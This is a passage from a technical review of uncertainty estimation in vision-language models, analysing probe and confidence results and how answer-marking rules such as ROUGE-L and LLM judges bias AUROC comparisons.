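| Best of ten text scores | 77.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 52.4 |
| Probe, last image token | 86.7 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 33.2 |
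| Probe, last eight prompt tokens | 79.4 | 62.7 | 65.9 | 52.3 |

In the first two columns, chance is the share of good outcomes, so 29.6% of answers are right when the model has recognised the entity. The "best of ten" row picks the best score for each model after the results are known, which overstates how well the text methods perform.

The figures for chance and for the text scores were probably swapped between the last two columns. Vo and colleagues reduced the number of damaged images to match the number of unknown entities, so chance in the third column should be about 50. In the fourth column, unrecallable facts can make up at most 36% of the two classes, judging by the published shares, so the printed chance figure of 49.8 is too high. It would also put the image-token probe 17 points below chance. With the figures swapped back, the prompt-token probe clearly beats the best text score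 at predicting whether naming the entity helps (52.3 against 34.0). Vo and colleagues read the column as printed and concluded that their best probe was only slightly ahead.

The first two columns don't depend on this correction, and the text scores are weak in both and, if anything, weaker on knowledge errors. Most answers about recognised entities are wrong, so even a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would reach only about 87 in the first column. The best text scores get about a quarter of the way from chance to that maximum. In the second column, where the maximum is 100, they get less than 3% of the way.

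However, the first column is a poor test of whether text scores catch perceptual errors. It measures how well a score separates unrecognised entities from recognised ones, so a score loses points for correctly flagging a wrong answer about a recognised moth. A direct test would compare right answers with errors on unrecognised entities and, separately, with errors that come from unknown facts. Vo and colleagues have the data for these comparisons but don't report them.

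### What the filter and the low accuracy contribute

Before the experiment, Vo and colleagues replaced each image with a white canvas and dropped every question that any of the four models still answered correctly. They also dropped yes-or-no and either-or questions. This left 77% of the PopVQA questions and 48% of the iNaturalist ones, 6,979 in total.

The white-canvas filter suits a study of recognition, but it puts text scores at a disadvantage. It removes questions where the language prior gives the right answer and keeps those where it gives a wrong one. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions confidently from the question alone and gets 30 right. It answers the other 60 from the image, with less confidence, and gets 24 right. A score that only separates the confident answers from the rest has an AUROC of 0.67. If the filter removes the 30 right answers that came from the prior,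 the remaining ten confident answers are all wrong, and the AUROC drops to 0.39. The real effect is surely milder, because a model can also answer differently once it sees the image. Still, Park and colleagues saw a similar drop on ViLP, where token entropy did no better than guessing when the image contradicted the usual answer.

Low accuracy alone doesn't explain why the text scores reach an AUC-PR of only about 30. If right and wrong answers had normally distributed scores of equal spread, a score with an AUROC of 0.70 would have an AUC-PR of about 49 at this accuracy. The prompt-token probe reaches 62.7 on the same questions, so it is possible to separate right from wrong answers better than the text scores do.

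Semantic entropy's weak result on knowledge errors is surprising because Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch made-up facts, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.79 in their text experiments. The filter is the most likely explanation. Scores for the dropped questions would test this, but the published results don't include them.

Token probabilities contain useful information here. A classifier trained on the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step of the answer reaches 53.6 on answer success, while sequence probability, which needs no training, reaches 30.0. The probabilities may indicate what kind of answer the model gave. For example, a country name is short and often right, while a tree's height range takes several tokens and is usually wrong. A classifier can learn these patterns without learning how uncertain the model is about a particular question.

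The prompt-token probe could use the same shortcut because it has access to the question, but it doesn't rely on it entirely. After training on PopVQA alone, it still reached 51.9 on the iNaturalist questions, where each of the four models gets fewer than 30% of its answers right after recognition.

Vo and colleagues also used the probes to choose a remedy for each question. Depending on the predicted cause, GPT-5 repaired the image, identified the entity, rewrote the question with the entity's name or supplied relevant facts, and then the model answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points, and in most settings the supplied facts contributed the largest share. An uncertainty score alone couldn't choose between these remedies. But Vo and colleagues didn't test giving every question the same help, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from matching remedies to questions.

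### Detecting damage is not detecting misperception

The probe scores 97.0 at telling damaged images from unknown entities, probably because it detects the damage. Every image in the first class has blur, noise and compression, and even the mildest version reduces the resolution to 75%. The images in the second class are the original photographs, most of them clear. A probe that responds to blur and noise could therefore separate the classes almost perfectly, whether or not the model misread anything.

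The transfer test fits this explanation, since blur looks much the same in a photograph of a moth as in one of a palace. After training on PopVQA, the probe scored 84.9 on iNaturalist, the best transfer of the four decisions. A fairer test would compare equally damaged images, some that the model still recognises and some that it doesn't. Vo and colleagues had such images, since some photographs remained recognisable even at the highest level of damage. They call this part of the study a controlled stress test and don't claim that it covers natural visual failures.

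Damage may also account for much of the 86.7 on recognition. Chance for Llama in that test is 66.3, so 33.7% of the examples were unrecognised. Unknown entities make up at most 26.4% of either dataset, so the damaged copies must make up the difference. If they are half of the unrecognised examples, a probe that perfectly detected damage but had no information about the entities would average about 85. The image-token probe scores barely more than that, and it doesn't lead on every model. On Qwen3-VL-8B it scored 81.4, below both chance (82.1) and sequence probability (85.1).

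### Confident errors in a model that rates its own sight

A different approach is to have the model rate its perception and its reasoning separately. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained Qwen3-VL and InternVL models with reinforcement learning to describe the image, reason, and then write one confidence for each part. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}.$$

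A visual confidence of 0.8 and a reasoning confidence of 1.0 give 0.89.

They had no labels for whether the model saw the image correctly, so they trained visual confidence on a substitute. This substitute is higher when masking 80% of the image changes the model's token probabilities more, and when the description has lower token entropy. Like VAUQ, it would rate a confident misreading as safe, so training would reward high visual confidence in the wrong reading.

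The researchers reviewed 1,000 samples by hand for the failure analysis. Visual hallucination was the main cause of wrong answers with an overall confidence above 0.40, ahead of faulty reasoning and reliance on priors instead of the image. Most right answers with a confidence below 0.50 involved visual details that were hard to make out. The analysis appears to use the trained model, and the weak training target could explain why confident visual errors remain.

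This doesn't show that models are more confident in their perceptual errors than in their other errors, because perceptual errors may just be more common. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that most of the mistakes made by Vision-R1, a VLM trained to reason, are perceptual. If 70% of all errors were perceptual and confidence didn't depend on the type of error, about 70% of the confident errors would be perceptual too. Xiao and colleagues didn't sort the low-confidence errors by type, so their results don't allow a comparison.

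The threshold of 0.40 is also low. A visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 give an overall confidence of 0.45, so an answer can count as confident even when the model outputs a low visual confidence.

The researchers also drew 1,000 problems at random and marked by hand whether the model had seen each image correctly. Untrained Qwen3-VL-4B gave high visual confidence whether or not it had seen the image correctly, while the trained version gave clearly lower confidence when it had misseen something. Marking perception separately matters because misseeing doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In *Do You See Me* (2025), 29.0% of the correct answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a visual error somewhere in the response.

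In the other test, Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath, a set of maths problems with figures:

| Mean confidence on DynaMath | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Trained with one overall confidence | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Trained with separate confidences | 0.83 | 0.22 |

The untrained model still gives a confidence of 0.70 when it has no image, although its accuracy is only 49% with one.

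Training a model to state two confidences improves how well they rank its answers, raising average AUROC from 0.52 to 0.76 over 13 benchmarks. Training with a single confidence reaches 0.69, and training with two confidences but no visual target reaches 0.68, so asking for a second number didn't help by itself. The gain over single-confidence training came from the visual target and from penalising errors more heavily during training where visual certainty is low.

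### Results split by type of visual error

Few studies split uncertainty results by the cause of the error, but some report results for errors that can only be visual, such as a wrong colour in an image description. *GLSim* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark wrong attributes (a blue car described as red) and wrong relations (a cat under a table described as on it) in descriptions of 500 photographs. Token entropy scored 52 to 56 out of 100 at detecting these errors, little better than guessing.

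The pattern is similar but less extreme for hallucinated objects. On 1,000 photographs, the attention-based score in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) reaches an AUROC of 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, clearly higher than four scores computed from the output probabilities. But Chen, Yang and colleagues found that attention-based scores can do well partly because of word position, so this lead may not mean that the score is better at detecting errors of seeing.

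Probes also detect some visual errors better than others. Kogilathota and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.88 for their question-token probe on errors about objects, while attribute errors and a mixed "other" group were the hardest to detect. On attributes, the question-token probe scored 0.24 higher than the vision-encoder probe, which has no access to the question.

Counting produces a different kind of failure. In *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (2025), models compared the numbers of objects. For Qwen-7B and GPT-4o mini, uncertainty couldn't reliably separate right from wrong answers when the counts differed by one, but did better when they differed by four or more. The models may be confident in their miscounts. It is equally possible that they can't tell six objects from seven and guess, in which case no score could show which individual answers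 are wrong.

Two studies of VLM reasoning suggest why token entropy has trouble with visual errors. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) removed the image and measured how much the hidden state changed at each response token. It changed less at high-entropy tokens than at tokens whose hidden states resembled those of the image, so entropy seems to reflect mainly uncertainty about language. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) finds that entropy is more informative when combined with a measure of how much each token depends on the image. Entropy falls steadily as that dependence grows in correct reasoning, but not in wrong reasoning. Among tokens where the two measures were badly mismatched, 68.5% were perception errors and 18.8% were reasoning errors. As with *VL-Calibration*, we can't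 tell whether the mismatch identifies perception errors in particular without knowing what share of all errors they make up.

### The verdict for each family

The evidence that a method works less well on perceptual errors is strongest for stated confidence. Stated confidence hardly fell when researchers degraded photographs, even where accuracy collapsed, and Qwen3-VL-4B gave high visual confidence whether or not it had seen the image correctly. However, OpenAI's o3 was much better calibrated on images than other models, and training can teach a small model to lower its confidence. Models may also express doubt in their reasoning without putting it into a number. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), most errors on visual illusions began with a misperception, yet the models often wrote words such as "maybe" when the image conflicted with what they knew.

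Token-level scores work less well on some perceptual errors. Token entropy is close to chance at detecting attribute and relation errors in descriptions. Qwen2-VL-2B's internal confidence ranked answers poorly in severe low light, though it ranked them well under glare and motion blur. Token probabilities probably fail only when the encoder's vectors point clearly to a wrong answer. No study has shown that token-level scores do worse on perceptual errors than on knowledge errors in the same models. The closest test, by Vo and colleagues, found them weak on both.

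Sampling-based scores plausibly miss errors of seeing, but there is little direct evidence for this. In several published examples, every sample gives the same wrong answer. The weak results on ViLP may not be due to misreading, because that benchmark tests language priors with clear images. There is no count of how often samples agree on a misreading compared with how often they agree on a false fact. Such a count would be fairly easy to make by running the model again with the image cropped to the relevant detail, since an answer that changes with the crop was probably a misreading.

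P(True) has the best results on one kind of perceptual error, hallucinated objects. When Wang and Lai asked models about each object separately, the probability of "yes" detected these errors better than their probe did, although the models still confirmed many objects they had invented. Objects are an easy case, and Vo and colleagues did not include P(True) in their test. Self-judgement may also get worse during long reasoning. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got worse at judging claims about the image as its reasoning went on, and by the end it did hardly better than guessing.

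Studies have not shown that probes do worse on perceptual errors, and probes outperform the text scores in most of the tests closest to this question. But those tests used either object questions, which inflate probes' results, or artificially damaged images, where a probe can detect the damage without any information about what the model saw. The clearest known weakness, found by Li and colleagues, is that a probe at the end of a sentence misses a single wrong word in the middle. Studies have not yet tested whether a probe can detect a misread digit in a sharp photograph.

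## How answers are marked right or wrong

Every AUROC, calibration error and coverage figure in this report depends on marking each answer right or wrong. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark because a program only has to compare option numbers. Free-form answers are much harder. For example, Wang and colleagues tried a string search on counting answers, and it missed most of the right ones.

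### Five ways to mark an answer

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a leather couch with a blue blanket. The question is "What is the dog lying on?" and the reference answer is "couch". The simplest rule, exact match, counts only "couch" as right.

Many visual question sets include ten human answers per question. VQA Accuracy leaves out each human answer in turn, counts how many of the other nine match the model's answer, divides by three and caps the result at 1. It then averages the ten results. A model's answer scores 0.3 if it matches one human answer, 0.6 for two, 0.9 for three and 1 for four or more. AUROC requires each answer to be marked either right or wrong, so researchers also have to choose a cut-off score.

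Other rules measure similarity and apply a threshold. ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It then combines two shares, the sequence's share of the answer and its share of the reference, into one number called F1. If the reference is a single word and an answer of $n$ words contains it, the result is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{n} \cdot 1}{\frac{1}{n} + 1} = \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

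When the reference is one word and the word-overlap score must reach a common threshold of 0.3, an answer can pass only if it has at most five words. "The meter shows a reading of 4817" scores 0.25 against the reference "4817" and fails, although it is correct. The misreading "The meter reads 4317" scores 0.75 against the reference "The meter reads 4817" and passes. Embedding measures such as BERTScore compare vectors instead of words.

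An LLM judge is a language model that compares the answer with the reference, usually without the image. People can also mark the answers. The table shows how each rule treats three answers about the dog. The last answer gets the colour of the blanket wrong.

| Marking rule | "Sofa" | "A leather couch" | "The dog is lying on a couch with a red blanket" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with "couch" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
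| Ten human answers (eight "couch", two "sofa"), cut-off 0.5 | Right (0.6) | Wrong (0) | Wrong (0) |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | Wrong (0) | Right (0.5) | Wrong (0.17) |
| LLM judge without the image | Right | Right | Probably right |
| Person who sees the image | Right | Right | Depends on the instructions |

### How closely automatic marks match people

*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) compared several of these rules with human marks on about 22,000 answers from four question-answering systems. Five crowd workers saw each image and question and marked the answer right or wrong. An answer scored 1 if at least four of them marked it right, 0.5 if two or three did, and 0 otherwise. The LLM judge received the question, the reference answers and eight worked examples, but no image. It wrote a reason and then a rating from 1 to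 3.

The table gives the rank correlation between each rule and the human scores. VQAv2 has ten reference answers per question and VG-QA has one. BLIP-2 generates free-form answers, while the BLIP model in the third column was trained on short answers from VG-QA.

| Correlation with people | BLIP-2 on VQAv2 | BLIP-2 on VG-QA | Trained BLIP on VQAv2 | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
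| BERTScore | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The judge helps most when there is only one reference answer. For the model trained on short answers, exact matching does just as well. Mañas and colleagues point out that this model is wrong more often and that exact matching rejects wrong answers reliably, while a judge can be too lenient. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?"

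Embedding measures do worse than exact matching overall, partly because "the man on the left" and "the man on the right" have very similar vectors. They are particularly unsuitable for studying perceptual errors, because a misread direction, digit or colour often changes only one word in the answer.

Exact matching mostly errs by marking right answers wrong. VQA Accuracy was below 0.5 for 3,601 answers (16% of the total) that at least four of the five people accepted, and high for only 379 answers that people rejected. People rejected roughly 7,600 answers, counting each half score as half an answer, so about a third of the answers that exact matching would mark wrong were right.

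Mañas and colleagues sorted 400 of these rejected right answers by cause, placing some in more than one category. In 34% of cases the question had several acceptable answers, in 28% the answer differed from the references in detail or wordiness, and in 21% it was a synonym. In 8% the people had made the mistake.

Human marks are also imperfect. The workers' agreement coefficient was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mañas and colleagues looked at ten answers with maximal disagreement and found that some workers were too lenient and some answers were hard to judge. No automatic rule could correlate perfectly with marks this noisy.

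The judges in that study are also old by now. The newer GPT-4's marks matched people's on 97% of the sample that Kogilathota and colleagues checked. At the rates Mañas and colleagues paid, a similar check with five human marks on each of 500 answers would cost less than $50 in wages.

### Judges that don't receive the image

In the twelve-model comparison by Seifi and colleagues, the GPT-4o judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and marks whether the two answers match in meaning. This measures agreement with the reference, so an error in the reference can make the mark wrong.

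Some references in FSVQA200, the sentence-length set, are garbled. For the question "Are these adult giraffes?", the reference is "No, these adult are not giraffes." A model that answers "No, these are young giraffes" agrees with the reference's probable meaning but contradicts its literal wording. A person could settle this by looking at the photograph, but a judge without it has to guess. P(True)'s lead on sentence-length answers comes only from this set.

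A judge without the image also can't detect the red blanket in the example above, because the reference doesn't mention a blanket. To partly make up for the missing image, Mañas and colleagues added human-written image descriptions to one judge's prompt. The judge's overall correlation with people barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669, rising in three of the four settings and falling in the other. This is a weak test of what a judge would gain from the image, since a general description often leaves out the detail the question asks about.

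Giving the judge the image creates a different risk, because the judge may misread the same things as the model it marks. In an earlier example, misreadings that a score couldn't detect lowered its overall AUROC from 0.90 to 0.70. If the judge shares every misreading and marks those answers right, the reported AUROC is 0.90 because the test no longer counts them as errors. A reference answer in the prompt should reduce this risk if the judge uses it over its own reading.

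The meaning of agreement with people also depends on what those people judged. The workers in Mañas and colleagues saw the image but no references, so they judged whether the answer was true. In a text study by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, annotators compared the answer with the reference and were told to ignore their own knowledge. High agreement with such annotators shows that a judge is good at comparing answers, but not that the references are right.

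### What random marking errors do to AUROC

Suppose that 10% of the answers marked wrong are right and 10% of those marked right are wrong, and that these errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, and draw one answer from each group. In 81% of pairs both marks are correct, and the score ranks the pair properly with probability $A$. In 1% both marks are incorrect, so the pair is reversed and the probability is $1-A$. In the other 18%, both answers are right or both are wrong, and the ranking is a coin toss. The measured AUROC is

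$$\hat A = 0.81A + 0.01(1-A) + 0.18 \times 0.5 = 0.10 + 0.80A.$$

An AUROC of 0.75 becomes 0.70. A gap of 0.03 between two methods becomes 0.024, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many questions. Santilli and colleagues derive the general version, which simplifies to

$$\hat A - 0.5 = (1 - e_w - e_r)(A - 0.5),$$

where $e_w$ is the share of answers marked wrong that are right, and $e_r$ the share of answers marked right that are wrong. Random errors pull every method toward 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough questions the ranking survives as long as $e_w + e_r$ is below 1. A study that checks a sample by hand can estimate the two shares and undo the shrinkage.

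A judge's errors distort AUROC by an amount that depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the judge. If a judge mislabels 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, the judge marks 90 right answers and 90 wrong answers as wrong. Half of the answers marked wrong are then actually right, and a true AUROC of 0.75 is measured as 0.62. For a model with 50% accuracy, the same judge would give 0.70. Comparing AUROC between models of different accuracy is therefore risky even when the same judge marks all the answers.

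Even 97% agreement may not be enough when few answers are wrong. In the study by Kogilathota and colleagues, only about 7% of answers to attribute questions are wrong. If 3% of the marks on those questions were incorrect, split evenly between the two directions, about 21% of the answers marked wrong would actually be right. A true AUROC of 0.90 would then be measured as about 0.81.

### Errors that depend on the answer

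Marking errors distort an evaluation more when they are related to something that the uncertainty score also measures. For example, a test set might have 60 right and 40 wrong answers, with half of each group written as one word and half as a full sentence. Answer length is then unrelated to correctness and has an AUROC of 0.5. If the answers are marked using ROUGE-L against one-word references and every full sentence fails, only the 30 right one-word answers are still marked right. The AUROC of length rises to 0.86, while a useful uncertainty score that is unrelated to length falls from its true AUROC of 0.75 to 0.64.

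Many uncertainty scores, such as sequence probability, partly measure the length of an answer. Santilli and colleagues show that the measured AUROC is too high if the marking rule tends to accept answers with low uncertainty scores, and too low if it tends to reject them. Length is the easiest case to find, but they suggest that unusual words could also raise a model's uncertainty while reducing the answer's overlap with the reference. The style of an answer might likewise affect both an LLM judge and a model's stated confidence.

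Refusals cause a similar problem on images. *The Illusion of Progress* counts every refusal as a wrong answer, and a judge that compares a refusal with a reference answer will usually mark it wrong too. When a refusal is justified because the photograph is unreadable, marking it wrong favours scores that pick up long answers and penalises P(True).

Because a probe trains on the marks, it can also learn their errors. If a rule marks long correct answers wrong, the probe learns to flag long answers, and this raises its score on a test marked by the same rule. Santilli and colleagues trained probes on marks from an LLM judge and, separately, on marks from a version of ROUGE-L. Probes were among the methods whose relative performance changed most with the marking rule.

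### Marking the same answers again

The clearest evidence that this happens in practice comes from text. *The Illusion of Progress* marked answers from two language models, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, on three question sets, once using ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini as judge. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three sets. Effective rank, which that paper introduced, measures how widely a model's hidden states spread, as EigenScore does.

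| ROUGE-L → LLM judge | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.77 → 0.64 | 0.77 → 0.61 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.78 → 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.74 → 0.57 |

On Llama, effective rank drops from first place to fourth and semantic entropy rises from third to first. On Mistral, semantic entropy overtakes EigenScore. The methods most correlated with answer length lost most. The correlation is between 0.76 and 0.89 for effective rank and EigenScore, and between 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. The exception is perplexity on Llama, which lost nothing despite a correlation of 0.84.

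The paper reports a drop of up to 45.9%, which exaggerates the effect. The value fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a drop of 31% from the original value. The paper's percentage is higher because it divides the difference by the lower number.

Three annotators also marked 200 of Mistral's answers. Their agreement was 0.72 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 with ROUGE-L. The annotators judged 74% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini marked wrong to be wrong, but only 40% of those that ROUGE-L marked wrong. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers.

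Part of the gap between the two marking methods comes from the prompt. Including five example answers in the prompt narrowed the gap for most scores, probably because the models copied the short format of the references. For perplexity on Mistral, the gap stayed almost as large.

Santilli and colleagues varied the marking more widely, testing seven rules across eight uncertainty methods, four models and four question sets. The ranking of the methods changed with the rule. Counting the words or characters in the answer was competitive under word-overlap and embedding rules but came last under LLM judges. LLM judges agreed best with human marks on 450 answers and gave more stable rankings.

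The two studies disagree about how well answer length predicts correctness when an LLM judge does the marking. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the length of a single Mistral answer still has an AUROC of 0.69, as high as EigenScore's. The difference may come from the prompts, since Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, which leaves little variation in length. Counting refusals as wrong may also have made length more predictive in *The Illusion of Progress*.

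*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) picks the marking rule that most favours each uncertainty method, then counts how often the method ranks in the top three under that rule. Anyone promoting a new score could do the same, deliberately or not, by trying several rules and reporting only the most favourable one.

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated this kind of test on VLMs. Seifi and colleagues used one judge and one prompt for all models, so their results can't show how much their ranking depends on the judge. Their multiple-choice results probably depend little on it, because there the judge only has to match option numbers. The results on MM-Vet, FSVQA200 and the long answers could depend on it more. Repeating the test would only require marking the VLMs' existing answers again.

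Park and colleagues report different results for semantic entropy on MM-Vet than Huy and colleagues do. Marking both sets of answers with the same rule would also show how much of that difference comes from how the answers were marked.

### One mark for a long answer

A description of a photograph can make ten claims but is marked right or wrong as a whole. If each claim is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In the annotated descriptions that Li and colleagues used, 29% of sentences and 64% of whole answers contained an error. If each answer had four sentences and errors were independent, about 75% of answers would contain an error, so errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

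Marking a whole answer wrong if it contains any error favours uncertainty scores that rise with answer length, even when every mark is accurate. For example, suppose half of the answers contain two claims, half contain ten, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right. About 10% of the short answers and 40% of the long ones will contain an error. A score that only counts claims would have an AUROC of 0.70, although it has no information about which claim is wrong or whether the model was unsure.

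Seifi and colleagues acknowledge that a whole answer may be marked wrong because of one wrong claim, and that their marks don't distinguish invented content from omissions, excessive caution or partly right answers. A judge that sees only the reference can also make the opposite mistake and accept an answer with false details that the reference doesn't cover. Which mistake is more common probably depends on how detailed the reference is.

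Marking each claim in an answer separately shows whether an uncertainty score can identify the false ones. Wang and Lai did this for objects, using photographs with annotated contents. A short reference answer isn't enough to check ten claims, so this approach needs annotated images or people to check the claims against the picture. It also needs an uncertainty score for each claim. Token-level methods can compute one from that claim's tokens alone, but the usual version of semantic entropy gives one number for the whole answer.

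Marking each claim separately also misses omissions. If a user asks for the reading on an electricity meter and the model accurately describes only the wall around it, every claim is marked right even though the answer is useless to the user. Whole-answer marks are more relevant when deciding whether to show an answer, while claim marks are better for deciding which sentence to check.

### Images with several right answers

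In an example from Mañas and colleagues, an image of a person on skis comes with the question "What are the sticks for?" People answered "balance", "pushing" and "skating". If only one of these is the reference answer, a model that gives another is marked wrong.

These marking errors favour sampling-based scores. Suppose 100 questions have one acceptable answer, which the model always gives, and another 100 have two, which the model gives equally often. Semantic entropy is 0 on the first group and 0.69 on the second. The model is never wrong, but marking against a single reference counts half of its answers in the second group as errors. Semantic entropy then detects these supposed errors with an AUROC of 0.83, although it only separates questions with one acceptable answer from questions with two.

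This might have affected one result in the twelve-model comparison. When Seifi and colleagues removed the answer options from two multiple-choice sets and kept the text of the right option as the only reference answer, accuracy fell from 65% to 36%. AUROC rose by 0.06 for semantic entropy, 0.08 for kernel language entropy and 0.03 for token entropy, but fell by 0.02 for P(True). They attribute the gain to the greater variety of free-form answers. But a question written with options in mind can have many acceptable answers without them, and marking all but one wrong would also raise the AUROC of the sampling-based scores.

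Ten human answers reduce this problem, since they usually include the common alternatives. They also show which questions people disagree on, as in the VizWiz items that Wang and colleagues sorted by cause of disagreement. A study can report its results with and without those questions, or it can keep the half marks that Mañas and colleagues used. An answer that half of the people accept then counts as half right and half wrong in the AUROC calculation.
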